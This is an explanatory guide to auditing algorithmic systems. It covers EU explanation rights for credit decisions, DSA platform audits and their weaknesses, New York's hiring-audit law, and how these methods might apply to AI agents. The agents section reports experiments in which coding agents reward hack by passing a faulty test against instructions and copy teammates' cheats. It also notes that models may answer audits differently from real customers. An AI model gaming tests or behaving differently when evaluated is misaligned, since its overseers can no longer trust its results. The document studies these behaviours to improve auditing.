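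The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it to contest the decision. A detailed description of every step isn't enough either, according to the commentary.

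The Court suggested that a firm could explain how far different data would have changed the result, in effect a counterfactual explanation. The Court's summary describes this only as something that could be appropriate, although the legal commentary presents it as a requirement. In an invented example, an adequate explanation to CK might be that the bureau used her age, two addresses and an unpaid invoice, that the invoice lowered her score from 71 to 54, and that the phone company normally refuses anyone below 60. She could then check the invoice. But the bureau may not know the phone company's threshold, in which case she would have to ask the company too.

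If the bureau considers some of this a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much to release. National law can't impose a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. According to the commentary, the outcome also shouldn't be a refusal to provide any information at all. In CK's case, an authority might let the bureau withhold its full table of weights but make it disclose the 17-point effect of the invoice, since that effect is very important to CK and of little use to a competitor.

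CK had won in a national court but had to litigate again to learn what that ruling entitled her to. Few people would do that over €10 a month. There appear to be no public figures on how often human review reverses an automated refusal, so an auditor should ask lenders for the number of requests, the number of reversals and the time each review took. A reversal rate near zero could mean that the model is very accurate or that reviewers approve its decisions without checking them. Giving reviewers some files with known errors would help show which explanation is right.

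### New consumer credit rules since 20 November 2026

The new Consumer Credit Directive gives loan applicants broader rights than the GDPR in one respect. They apply whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Under Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the applicant can:

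- obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- express a view to the lender
- request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

A lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell the applicant about the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. Lenders can't base a credit assessment only on credit history, and they can't use data from social networks. They must document their procedures and keep the information they used, so regulators have records to inspect.

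But Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require a different person to carry it out. Applicants also have to ask for the explanation, whereas US lenders must provide reasons or offer them. The lender has to give the explanation but may not know how a bureau calculated its score, so an applicant should send the bureau a GDPR request at the same time. The directive doesn't cover mortgages or an ordinary phone subscription like the one CK wanted.

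A directive also needs national legislation. Member states had to pass theirs by 20 November 2025 and apply it a year later, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023). On 1 October 2026, the European Commission gave Portugal and 15 other countries that had missed the deadline two more months to pass their laws, as Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026) reports. Spain had still not passed its reform by 20 November 2026, when the rules were due to apply, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026).

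In a country without a law implementing the directive, an applicant generally can't enforce it directly against a private lender. National courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and the GDPR applies regardless. Before advising anyone to request a review under Article 18, an auditor should find the national provision that grants that right.

### The AI Act's right to explanation

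The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association, reports that the start date for the duties on such systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Under the Act's right to explanation, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can also ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

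It isn't clear whether people can already use this right against a lender. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation that the European Union published in July 2026 postpones only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right therefore took effect in August. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk, and nobody can use the right, until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, which already includes credit scoring.

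A second change creates a longer-lasting problem for applicants. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use when the duties start only if their design later changes significantly. The law firm Cooley says this exemption covers a system's type and model, so a supplier can keep selling an old model without new obligations. A bureau with an unchanged scoring system might therefore stay outside Article 86 even after December 2027, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

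Article 86 may have little effect on borrowers, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An applicant refused a loan should rely on the GDPR and the national version of the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 could matter more to someone like CK if an employee had made the decision with some help from a score, because the other two laws might not require an explanation in that case.

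### Controls over a feed

Users of a recommender rarely receive a decision they can appeal, but they can change some of its settings. The DSA requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, such as a chronological feed. The stated parameters are general, so they don't explain why a particular person saw a particular post.

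The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* on 17 September 2026. The guidelines advise platforms to present the options with and without profiling equally, not to nudge users towards profiling, and to respect their choice. While the option without profiling is on, the platform should stop collecting data to profile the user.

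An auditor could test that last point with sock puppets. They would create matched accounts, turn profiling off, and have half watch cycling videos and half watch gardening videos, without following or liking anything. After a week, they would turn profiling on and compare the first recommendations. If the cycling accounts are shown more cycling videos than the gardening accounts, the platform has probably used data it shouldn't have collected. If they aren't, the platform may still have collected the data for another purpose.

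The EDPB also accepts, in guidelines that don't bind courts, that showing someone specific content may sometimes count as an automated decision under the GDPR, notably when it can have serious consequences. Most recommendations wouldn't qualify, but a feed that repeatedly showed self-harm videos to a person in crisis might, and so might a system that hid job advertisements from someone looking for work. The user could then have a right to human intervention, though it isn't obvious what a reviewer would do about a feed that changes every few minutes. Reviewing the profile behind the feed would be more practical.

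The buttons that let users reject recommendations are often weak. In 2022 the non-profit Mozilla Foundation published a study of data that more than 22,000 YouTube users had donated through a browser extension. Pressing "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, compared with 11% for "Not interested". Turning off the algorithm does not remove all its effects either. In the experiment on X's feed, the accounts that people had followed while using the algorithm still shaped their chronological feed.

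Organisations can sometimes enforce these rights when individual users can't. In October 2025 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom won a court order requiring Meta to offer Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands an easily accessible feed that doesn't use profiling, and to remember their choice. Meta's apps had been returning users to the profiled feed.

### What pooled requests can reveal

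Even a perfect explanation of one person's result can't show them an interaction effect. Suppose a bureau marks some addresses as unverified, and a lender's software penalizes that mark much more heavily if the applicant has a thin credit file. An applicant with both problems learns that the lender refused them, but not what would have happened to people with only one problem or neither. An auditor could calculate this with white-box access to both systems, but would otherwise need other people's records.

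Suppose 400 people who applied to the same lender request their files and results and share them, with 100 people in each of these groups (the figures are invented):

| Share refused | Long credit history | Thin credit file |
|---|---|---|
| Verified address | 10% | 15% |
| Unverified address | 14% | 70% |

An unverified address alone adds 4 percentage points to the refusal rate, and a thin file alone adds 5. The interaction index, applied here to refusal rates, gives a further combined effect of

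$$70 - 14 - 15 + 10 = 51 \text{ percentage points},$$

with a 95% interval of roughly 36 to 66. If only 40 people took part, 10 in each group, the interval would stretch from about 5 to 97. The combined effect could also have another cause, such as lower incomes in the last group, so the auditor should compare people with similar incomes and then ask the lender about the rule.

A campaign that recruits only refused applicants can't find this effect, because the refusal rate in every group would be 100%. The campaign also needs approved applicants, and should preferably recruit people before they know the result. Participants should send the same request to the same firms within a few weeks, to reduce the chance that a firm updates its model between the first answers and the last. They should also ask for the date of each decision and the version of the score. If they include every lender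 they applied to, the auditor can also check for systemic rejection.

In 2018 AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany asked people to request their SCHUFA files and donate them, and more than 2,000 did. Journalists who analysed the files found people with poor scores but no negative entries, and found that different versions of the score gave the same person different ratings. The donors weren't a random sample and SCHUFA had not disclosed its weights, so the project couldn't establish how common these problems were or fully explain them.

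Uber drivers in the UK pooled trip records that they had obtained from the company under data protection law. In 2025 Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford analysed these records, which covered about 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. After Uber introduced a new pricing system, its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. A single driver would have struggled to tell this change from a few bad weeks. The before-and-after comparison can't prove that the new system caused the whole increase, since demand and the number of drivers may also have changed.

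Firms have a better trade-secret argument against pooled requests than against a single request. If a score is the sum of 40 weighted inputs and a constant, 41 applicants whose inputs vary enough could calculate the whole formula by pooling their exact inputs and scores. A secure server run by a regulator or university would let auditors look for interaction effects without publishing the weights, but applicants would have to trust the operator with their financial records.

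## Judge whether an audit report can be relied on

Few people can pool 400 credit files or run a thousand sock puppets. Most have to rely on a report by somebody else, often an auditor whom the audited company hired. A reader can put these questions to it:

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the auditor? | A regulator or an independent fund | The company, which has just replaced a critical auditor |
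| Who chose the scope? | The law, or the people affected | The company, or an auditor who left out the disputed parts |
| Which outcome did the auditor measure? | What users or applicants actually received | Whether a policy or a settings menu exists |
| What evidence did the auditor see directly? | Live tests, logs and samples that the auditor drew | Interviews and documents from the company |
| What would have counted as failure? | A threshold fixed in advance | The company's own definition, or none |
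| Could another team repeat the test? | Yes, from the dates, settings and sample sizes given | No, the report only says that the auditor "inspected" the system |

### Who hires the auditor

Article 37 of the DSA requires each of the largest platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it meets its duties under the Act and any code of conduct it has signed. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the safeguards. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and must stop after ten consecutive years. The platform has to provide the necessary data and can't interfere with the auditor's samples, but it still chooses and pays the auditor.

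The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. Many of the companies they audited were already doing business with them, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*.

X chose a smaller firm, FTI Consulting, which was the only auditor to give negative verdicts on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the law was unclear, that the European Commission was still investigating and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It also reports that X hired another firm, BDO, for the second round, and that BDO reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. X may have had reasons to switch other than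 the negative verdicts, and some audit rules require rotation. But readers can't take the disappearance of those verdicts as evidence that X improved.

Even a critical auditor can miss a serious breach. FTI Consulting (2024) audited X for the year to 23 August 2024. According to a press analysis that Zornetta quotes, FTI relied on X's internal processes and found that X complied with its duties towards outside researchers. The Commission later fined X for obstructing researchers, partly because of X's conduct during that year. A few test applications, sent without telling X who was behind them, might have exposed the problem.

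### Four audits of recommender controls

The DSA requires platforms that offer several versions of a recommender to let users switch between them. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors verified this duty in four first-round reports:

| Service and auditor | What the auditor checked | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, EY | Recommendations before and after changing the options | How much they changed |
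| Facebook and Instagram, EY | Whether users could easily find and select an option | Whether the option changed the feed |
| TikTok, KPMG | Whether the options worked throughout the year | The effect of all the changes TikTok made to its recommender, for which KPMG lacked evidence |

The Facebook and Instagram reports are nearly identical in method and conclusions. Some overlap is reasonable because Meta owns both services, but Solarova and colleagues suspect that the method was too coarse to tell one recommender from another. They also noticed that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, admitted the limits of the evidence, while other platforms got positive conclusions on claims without supporting figures. Ranking the services by these conclusions might therefore put TikTok last because KPMG was more candid.

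The comparison covered only the public versions of the reports, not their confidential annexes, and couldn't establish whether the auditors did what they described.

Finding a control in a menu is weak evidence that it works. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but kept returning users to the profiled one. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out that the auditor, EY, did not mention this as a problem. A year later, a Dutch court ordered Meta to remember users' choices. An auditor could have noticed the fault by selecting the option, closing the app and opening it again.

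### Whose definition of failure

EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on how to interpret the law. Where the DSA was vague, EY used Meta's own definitions, so "timely" handling of complaints meant within 72 hours, and users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content were those with at least seven violations in a year. The audit usefully made these definitions public, and 72 hours may be reasonable, but a company that sets its own deadline can pass by choosing an easy one.

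The Knight-Georgetown Institute quotes EY's explanation that many duties needed the audited company's own definitions because the terms were ambiguous. That is a fair complaint about the law, but an auditor can still state what it thinks a duty requires and let others disagree. When FTI had to decide whether X's terms and conditions were in plain language, it applied published readability tests and stated the benchmark. Without shared criteria, verdicts can't be compared. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how eight platforms let influencers disclose advertising. All eight passed, although their auditors seemed to understand the duty differently.

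The most important limit of an audit report may be in its disclaimers. EY states in its report on YouTube that it gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. A reader therefore can't learn from such an audit whether YouTube's recommender is safe, even if every verdict is positive.

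### Duties without a verdict

In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's, because the Commission was investigating them. The auditors reasoned that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Albert adds that they feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 allows auditors to skip a duty for this reason, and that FTI managed to audit X during an investigation. An auditor that fears liability could still report its tests and results without predicting what the Commission will decide.

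These gaps also distort the statistics. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round, some of which KPMG audits itself. It reports that positive verdicts on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, while "positive with comments" fell from 17% to 15% and negative verdicts from 11% to 6%. Each year's shares add up to 100%, so they leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

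Suppose an auditor fails a platform on 11 of 100 duties. The next year nothing improves, but the auditor withholds a verdict on five of the 11 because of an investigation. The share of negative verdicts falls from 11% to about 6% (6 of 95). Some of the improvement reported in actual audits may still be genuine, for instance because platforms wrote down procedures they had lacked. To check, a reader would have to compare the same duties on the same platforms across both years and count the missing verdicts.

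Overall verdicts are even less informative. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services got a negative one. X got one because so many investigations were open, although BDO had not failed it on any single duty. Facebook and Instagram got no overall verdict for the same reason.

### Pornhub in the 2026 round

The third round was still coming out at the start of December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that age checks would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. FTI rejected this reasoning.

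Auditors had a clearer standard for this duty than in the first round. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) explains that under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, letting users declare their own age is no longer enough. The guidelines aren't binding, but they give auditors a standard other than the platform's own definition.

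An audit can do little alone. Pornhub kept its policy despite the repeated verdict, and only a regulator or a court can force it to change. Readers also can't learn from the verdict how many children use the site. Scott and Jahangir caution that the audits and risk assessments don't show whether companies keep their users safe.

### Effects that cross platforms

Each Article 37 audit covers one service. EY audited both Facebook and Instagram, but wrote a separate report for each. If age checks on Pornhub sent children to other sites, Pornhub's audit would therefore not measure that effect.

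Suppose four video apps each limit a teenager to ten dieting videos a day, and auditors confirm that every app keeps to its limit. A teenager who uses all four can still see 40 a day. A video that one app removes may still reach the same teenager on another. To detect either effect, someone would have to follow the same people across services, for example through data donation.

Some of the other services may have no audit, because Article 37 covers only the largest. Zornetta notes that nobody formally verifies what smaller platforms disclose.

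The auditor also starts from a risk assessment that the platform wrote. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images that its chatbot Grok may have generated of people without their consent. X's 2026 assessment mostly treats such images as a risk from AI content made elsewhere. An auditor who checked only whether X had followed its own procedure could miss that choice.

### New York's hiring-algorithm law

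New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such software to "substantially assist" its decisions must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and race every year. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

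For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the audit reports and applicant notices of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). These figures don't prove that the others broke the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily enough, for example by giving its score more weight than any other factor. Employers judge that for themselves, so two with identical software can have different duties. Some may also have published reports that the students couldn't find, since the city keeps no central register.

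Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with low ratios also have a good reason not to publish them, because they could help someone sue. Suppose 200 employers use such tools, and 120 of them have ratios above 0.8. If 12 of those 120 publish their audits, along with one of the other 80, then 12 of the 13 published audits (92%) have ratios above 0.8, compared with 60% of all 200 employers.

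In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had handled complaints badly and reviewed companies inaccurately. The comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the department had found one, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations.

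Even with better enforcement, the audits would still be too narrow. Employers usually rent their tools, and neither they nor their auditors normally have access to the vendor's training data. Each audit also covers only one tool and does not track whether several employers reject the same people, so it could not have revealed the repeated rejections in the pymetrics data.

### Audit-washing

*AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, from the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, uses "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance that a company complies with laws or norms. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google had to obtain under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts ruled against Google in several cases during the same period. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals,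 so the company can pass without protecting privacy well.

Even an honest auditor can't make a company act on the findings. In 2020, two civil-rights specialists whom Facebook had commissioned published an 89-page report that called some of its decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them, and nobody could force it to keep that promise. A reader should therefore look for the company's dated response to each recommendation and check in the next report whether it did what it promised.

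Audit-washing would do more damage if passing an audit brought legal benefits. Goodman and Trehu (2023), in *Algorithmic Auditing*, mention that laws could make audits a condition of immunity from liability. People harmed by a badly audited system might then lose the right to sue.

### Check the evidence a company supplies

A report is more convincing if the auditor tested the company's evidence against something the company doesn't control. Wrong data usually has innocent causes, such as a broken export or two teams that count differently, but the same checks work whatever the cause:

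- Compare totals. Platforms publish how many posts they removed and also send a statement of reasons for each decision to a public EU database. If a platform reports a million removals and the database holds 930,000, the auditor should ask about the other 70,000. Second-round auditors did find duplicate and missing statements.
- Collect some data independently. In one test that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although these accounts had never commented. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have described the recommender wrongly.
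- Draw the sample without the company's help, from a complete list. EY's report on Facebook describes inspecting "a submission" of illegal content and confirming that the sender got a receipt. If 30% of senders got no receipt, a single test would still succeed 70% of the time. If 59 randomly chosen submissions all produce receipts, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% fail.
- Retain the logs. The company should keep dated records of decisions, model versions and settings, and the auditor should keep the test data. Either can deposit a cryptographic hash with the regulator, a short code calculated from a file that no longer matches if anyone edits it.
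- Report what the company couldn't produce. X told FTI that it had carried out a separate assessment of data-related risks, but never supplied it. FTI also couldn't confirm that X had kept the documents supporting its risk assessments, so it gave no verdict on that duty.

If an auditor suspects that a model's answers in the audit differ from those real customers get, they can compare the two sets of answers or use detectors like the ones Goyal and colleagues tested.

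### Remedies and their costs

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes that algorithm auditors work to published standards, as financial auditors do. In a "criterion audit", an accredited auditor checks a system against public criteria and publishes at least part of the result. Each criterion must be specific enough for the auditor to answer yes or no from the available evidence. For the feed without profiling, one criterion might be that a user who selects it, closes the app and reopens it still gets that feed. Solarova and colleagues warn that very rigid standards would not suit every platform or keep up with changing algorithms, so regulators would have to revise the criteria regularly.

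Lam and colleagues work for BABL AI, a company that sells such audits. They prefer the client to run the tests and the auditor to check the work. They argue that this is more efficient for large companies and that the auditor doesn't have to judge its own tests. But it also makes the auditor depend on the client's evidence, and that dependence is already the main weakness of the DSA audits. Rerunning a random selection of the client's tests would reduce it at moderate cost.

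Auditors often can't publish their methods or results because of confidentiality agreements with clients. Lam and colleagues propose only partial disclosure because they accept that companies have real security and intellectual-property concerns. But sample sizes, dates, pass marks and error rates rarely reveal how a model works, and without them nobody can repeat the test. Employers in New York have a stronger objection to disclosure, since publishing a bad result may expose them to a lawsuit. Legal protection for employers that publish and correct a problem would give them less reason to stay silent, though it could weaken applicants' claims.

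Lam and colleagues also mention letting governments select the auditors. A company could pay into a fund, which would appoint and pay the auditor. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the payment alone. The result also may not carry over to audits of algorithms, because smoke is easier to measure than damage to public debate.

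Outside research doesn't depend on the company's choice of auditor, provided the law protects researchers who test a platform without permission. It is much narrower than an Article 37 audit, because researchers using sock puppets can't inspect staffing or internal procedures, and Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that many such studies are hard to replicate. But it can influence the official audit. The EU's audit rules require an auditor who has reasonable doubts about compliance to run tests, including on algorithms, and Holznagel argues that substantive outside criticism can raise such doubts. Researchers can therefore make it harder for the auditor to rely only on the platform's documents by publishing a sock-puppet study before the yearly audit begins and sending it to the auditor.

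## Apply these methods to more capable AI systems

Suppose a lender uses AI agents to make its loan decisions. These agents are language models that plan a task, use software tools and pass work to one another. One agent reads the application, another orders the credit file, a third decides and a fourth checks the decision. An auditor can still ask whether residents of one district get loans. But many of the usual tests rely on three assumptions that can fail with agents: that the same input always produces the same output, that the auditor knows in advance which components will run, and that the system can't tell a test from a real application.

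Changing outputs are the easiest of these problems to handle. Unlike a pymetrics model, a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Suppose an agent approves a borderline application 70% of the time, whatever name is on it. If an auditor submits it once under each of two names, the decisions will differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, which could look like discrimination. The margin of error on the difference in approval rates is about 13 percentage points after 100 submissions under each name, and about 4 after 1,000. The auditor should also report the randomness, since identical applicants can get different answers because of it.

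Researchers have tried some of the earlier methods on language models. Others are so far only analogies with recommenders and credit scoring:

| Earlier method | Change needed for agents | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Test the whole chain | Include the other agents, their instructions and their shared records | Experiments on coding agents |
| Change one detail and compare | Repeat each version many times | Experiments on coding agents |
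| Follow outcomes across firms | Run the same cases through many models | Simulations |
| Match access to the question | Test on kinds of lie that the detector hasn't seen | Experiments on four language models |
| Trace a decision through its components | Log the tools and model versions used in each run | Analogy |
| Collect donated data | Follow whole conversations over months | Analogy |

### Cheating that spreads between agents

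*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether agents copy one another's cheating. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. It could instead submit correct code or report the fault. Agents in teams could also open a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

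Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An auditor who tested the agents only in isolation would have reported the 7% and missed the interaction effect.

Small details of the set-up had large effects. In one experiment, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who were not given it. An auditor who simplifies a system's instructions for a test may therefore test a different system.

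Catching cheats did not stop them from spreading. Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always with a "rejected" label. The agents had learned a working method from the record. A company that measured only how many cheats its reviewer caught would have missed this spread. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

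In their written reasoning, the agents often cited the acceptance as grounds for copying. Such reasoning can omit the real cause of a model's behaviour, so Vaid relied more on experiments that kept the cheat the same and changed only its label. An auditor can check an agent's stated reason for refusing a loan in the same way, by changing the fact it cites and rerunning the application many times.

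Models differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That is a good result, but it is still compatible with a true cheating rate of up to 3.5%. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

Vaid then planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It rose to only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. How far cheating spreads therefore depends on the problem, so an auditor should test several.

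Every task in these experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. A loan-checking agent might copy a colleague's forbidden shortcut in the same way, but these experiments did not test that.

### Fifty shippers and one favourite

Agents can also affect one another without seeing each other's work, as pricing algorithms do. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 agents, each arranging transport for a different company, chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. The agents used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Carriers had limited capacity, raised their prices when demand exceeded it and earned ratings from completed deliveries.

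On the first day, OpenAI's model gave the most popular carrier between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on which carriers the researchers had generated. When all three companies' models faced the same carriers, they chose the same one most often. It was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers, so each choice was sensible, but it couldn't serve everybody.

In the first five runs, the top three carriers' share of recent first choices fell from 79% on day one to 42% by the end, still above the 18% expected if the agents had chosen at random. Full carriers turned loads away, and newcomers got work. Meanwhile, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 units, and the shippers' surplus (the value of the transport minus its cost) halved. A one-day audit would have overestimated the lasting concentration and missed the price rise.

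Ezaki and colleagues then tried several remedies. Dividing the shippers among the three companies' models reduced the top three's final share from 46% (the average of ten runs) to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing the agents each carrier's remaining capacity reduced the share to 29% and raised the surplus from 0.19 to 0.41. The best remedy was a change to the platform, which an audit of the models alone would not have tested.

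These experiments used artificial carriers and fairly small models, and five runs were too few to rule out a modest benefit from mixing models. Concentration also occurred without language models. When every shipper used the same simple formula and saw all 20 carriers, the market served only 23% of loads.

### Shared errors across language models

Different companies' models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random wrong answers would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

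Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm ranked real résumés with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been

$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.3\%.$$

However, every firm used the same job description, so some of the agreement may have been about applicants who really were unsuitable.

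Shared errors also affect auditors who use one model to check another. In the same study, models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. Adding more judges may not help much. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten forecasting agents running the same model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The calculation uses the same correction as for sock puppets, with a correlation of about 0.68 between the agents' errors:

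$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.68} \approx 1.4.$$

A high correlation between AI models' forecast errors is weak evidence of shared reasoning unless the auditor compares it with the correlation that unrelated forecasts would produce. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Because all the models face the same outcomes, their errors would correlate even if their forecasts were unrelated. If half the answers were yes, two forecasters who independently picked random probabilities between 0 and 1 would have errors that correlate at 0.75.

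In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make the broader criticism that two models will agree more often than their accuracy predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, just as independent lenders tend to refuse the same high-risk borrowers. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in real data, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

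They also show that this correction can go too far. When they analysed only models of one type, questions that every model got wrong looked difficult, so the shared errors seemed to vanish. Adding other types of model made the errors reappear. They prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. An auditor should therefore try several baselines and include as many types of model as possible. The choice of baseline makes no difference to an applicant whom all 20 firms reject, so the auditor should count those applicants first and then look for the cause.

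### Whole systems and real users

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that evaluators concentrate on the model, or treat the finished product as a black box, and overlook what happens between them. They imagine a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes about feeling overwhelmed, a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress, even though each component could have passed its own test.

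An auditor could look for the cause by sending the same message with every combination of the database and the crisis detector turned on or off. If the report appears only when both are on, they are interacting. Two components have four combinations, but ten have 1,024. Agents make this harder because they may choose their tools while they work, so two runs of the same request can use different components. The auditor then needs a log of each run, which is a good reason to revive the idea of decision provenance that Singh and others proposed in 2018. Neumann and Singh offer an argument and an example but don't measure how often such cascades cause harm. Vaid's experiments show that the general problem is real, at least for coding agents.

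Personalised chatbots need a different kind of test because their answers can depend on months of conversation. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that current audits rest on three mistaken assumptions: that auditors can define harm without watching real use, that members of a demographic group experience harm alike, and that harm stays the same over time. For example, someone might at first enjoy a chatbot's suggestions of food from their culture but later find them stereotyped. A test using a simulated user with no history wouldn't reveal that change.

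This is a good argument for following volunteers over time, but studying them can't replace controlled tests. Cha deliberately limits the argument to harms that people notice and can report. Users can't tell on their own whether a chatbot recommends worse loans to them than to other people. Matched accounts can reveal that difference if the auditor gives them realistic histories. Cha also warns that asking people to keep explaining what harms them creates extra work for minorities and reduces their privacy. Auditors could reduce that burden by paying participants and letting them delete conversations before donating the rest.

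### Six days at OpenAI

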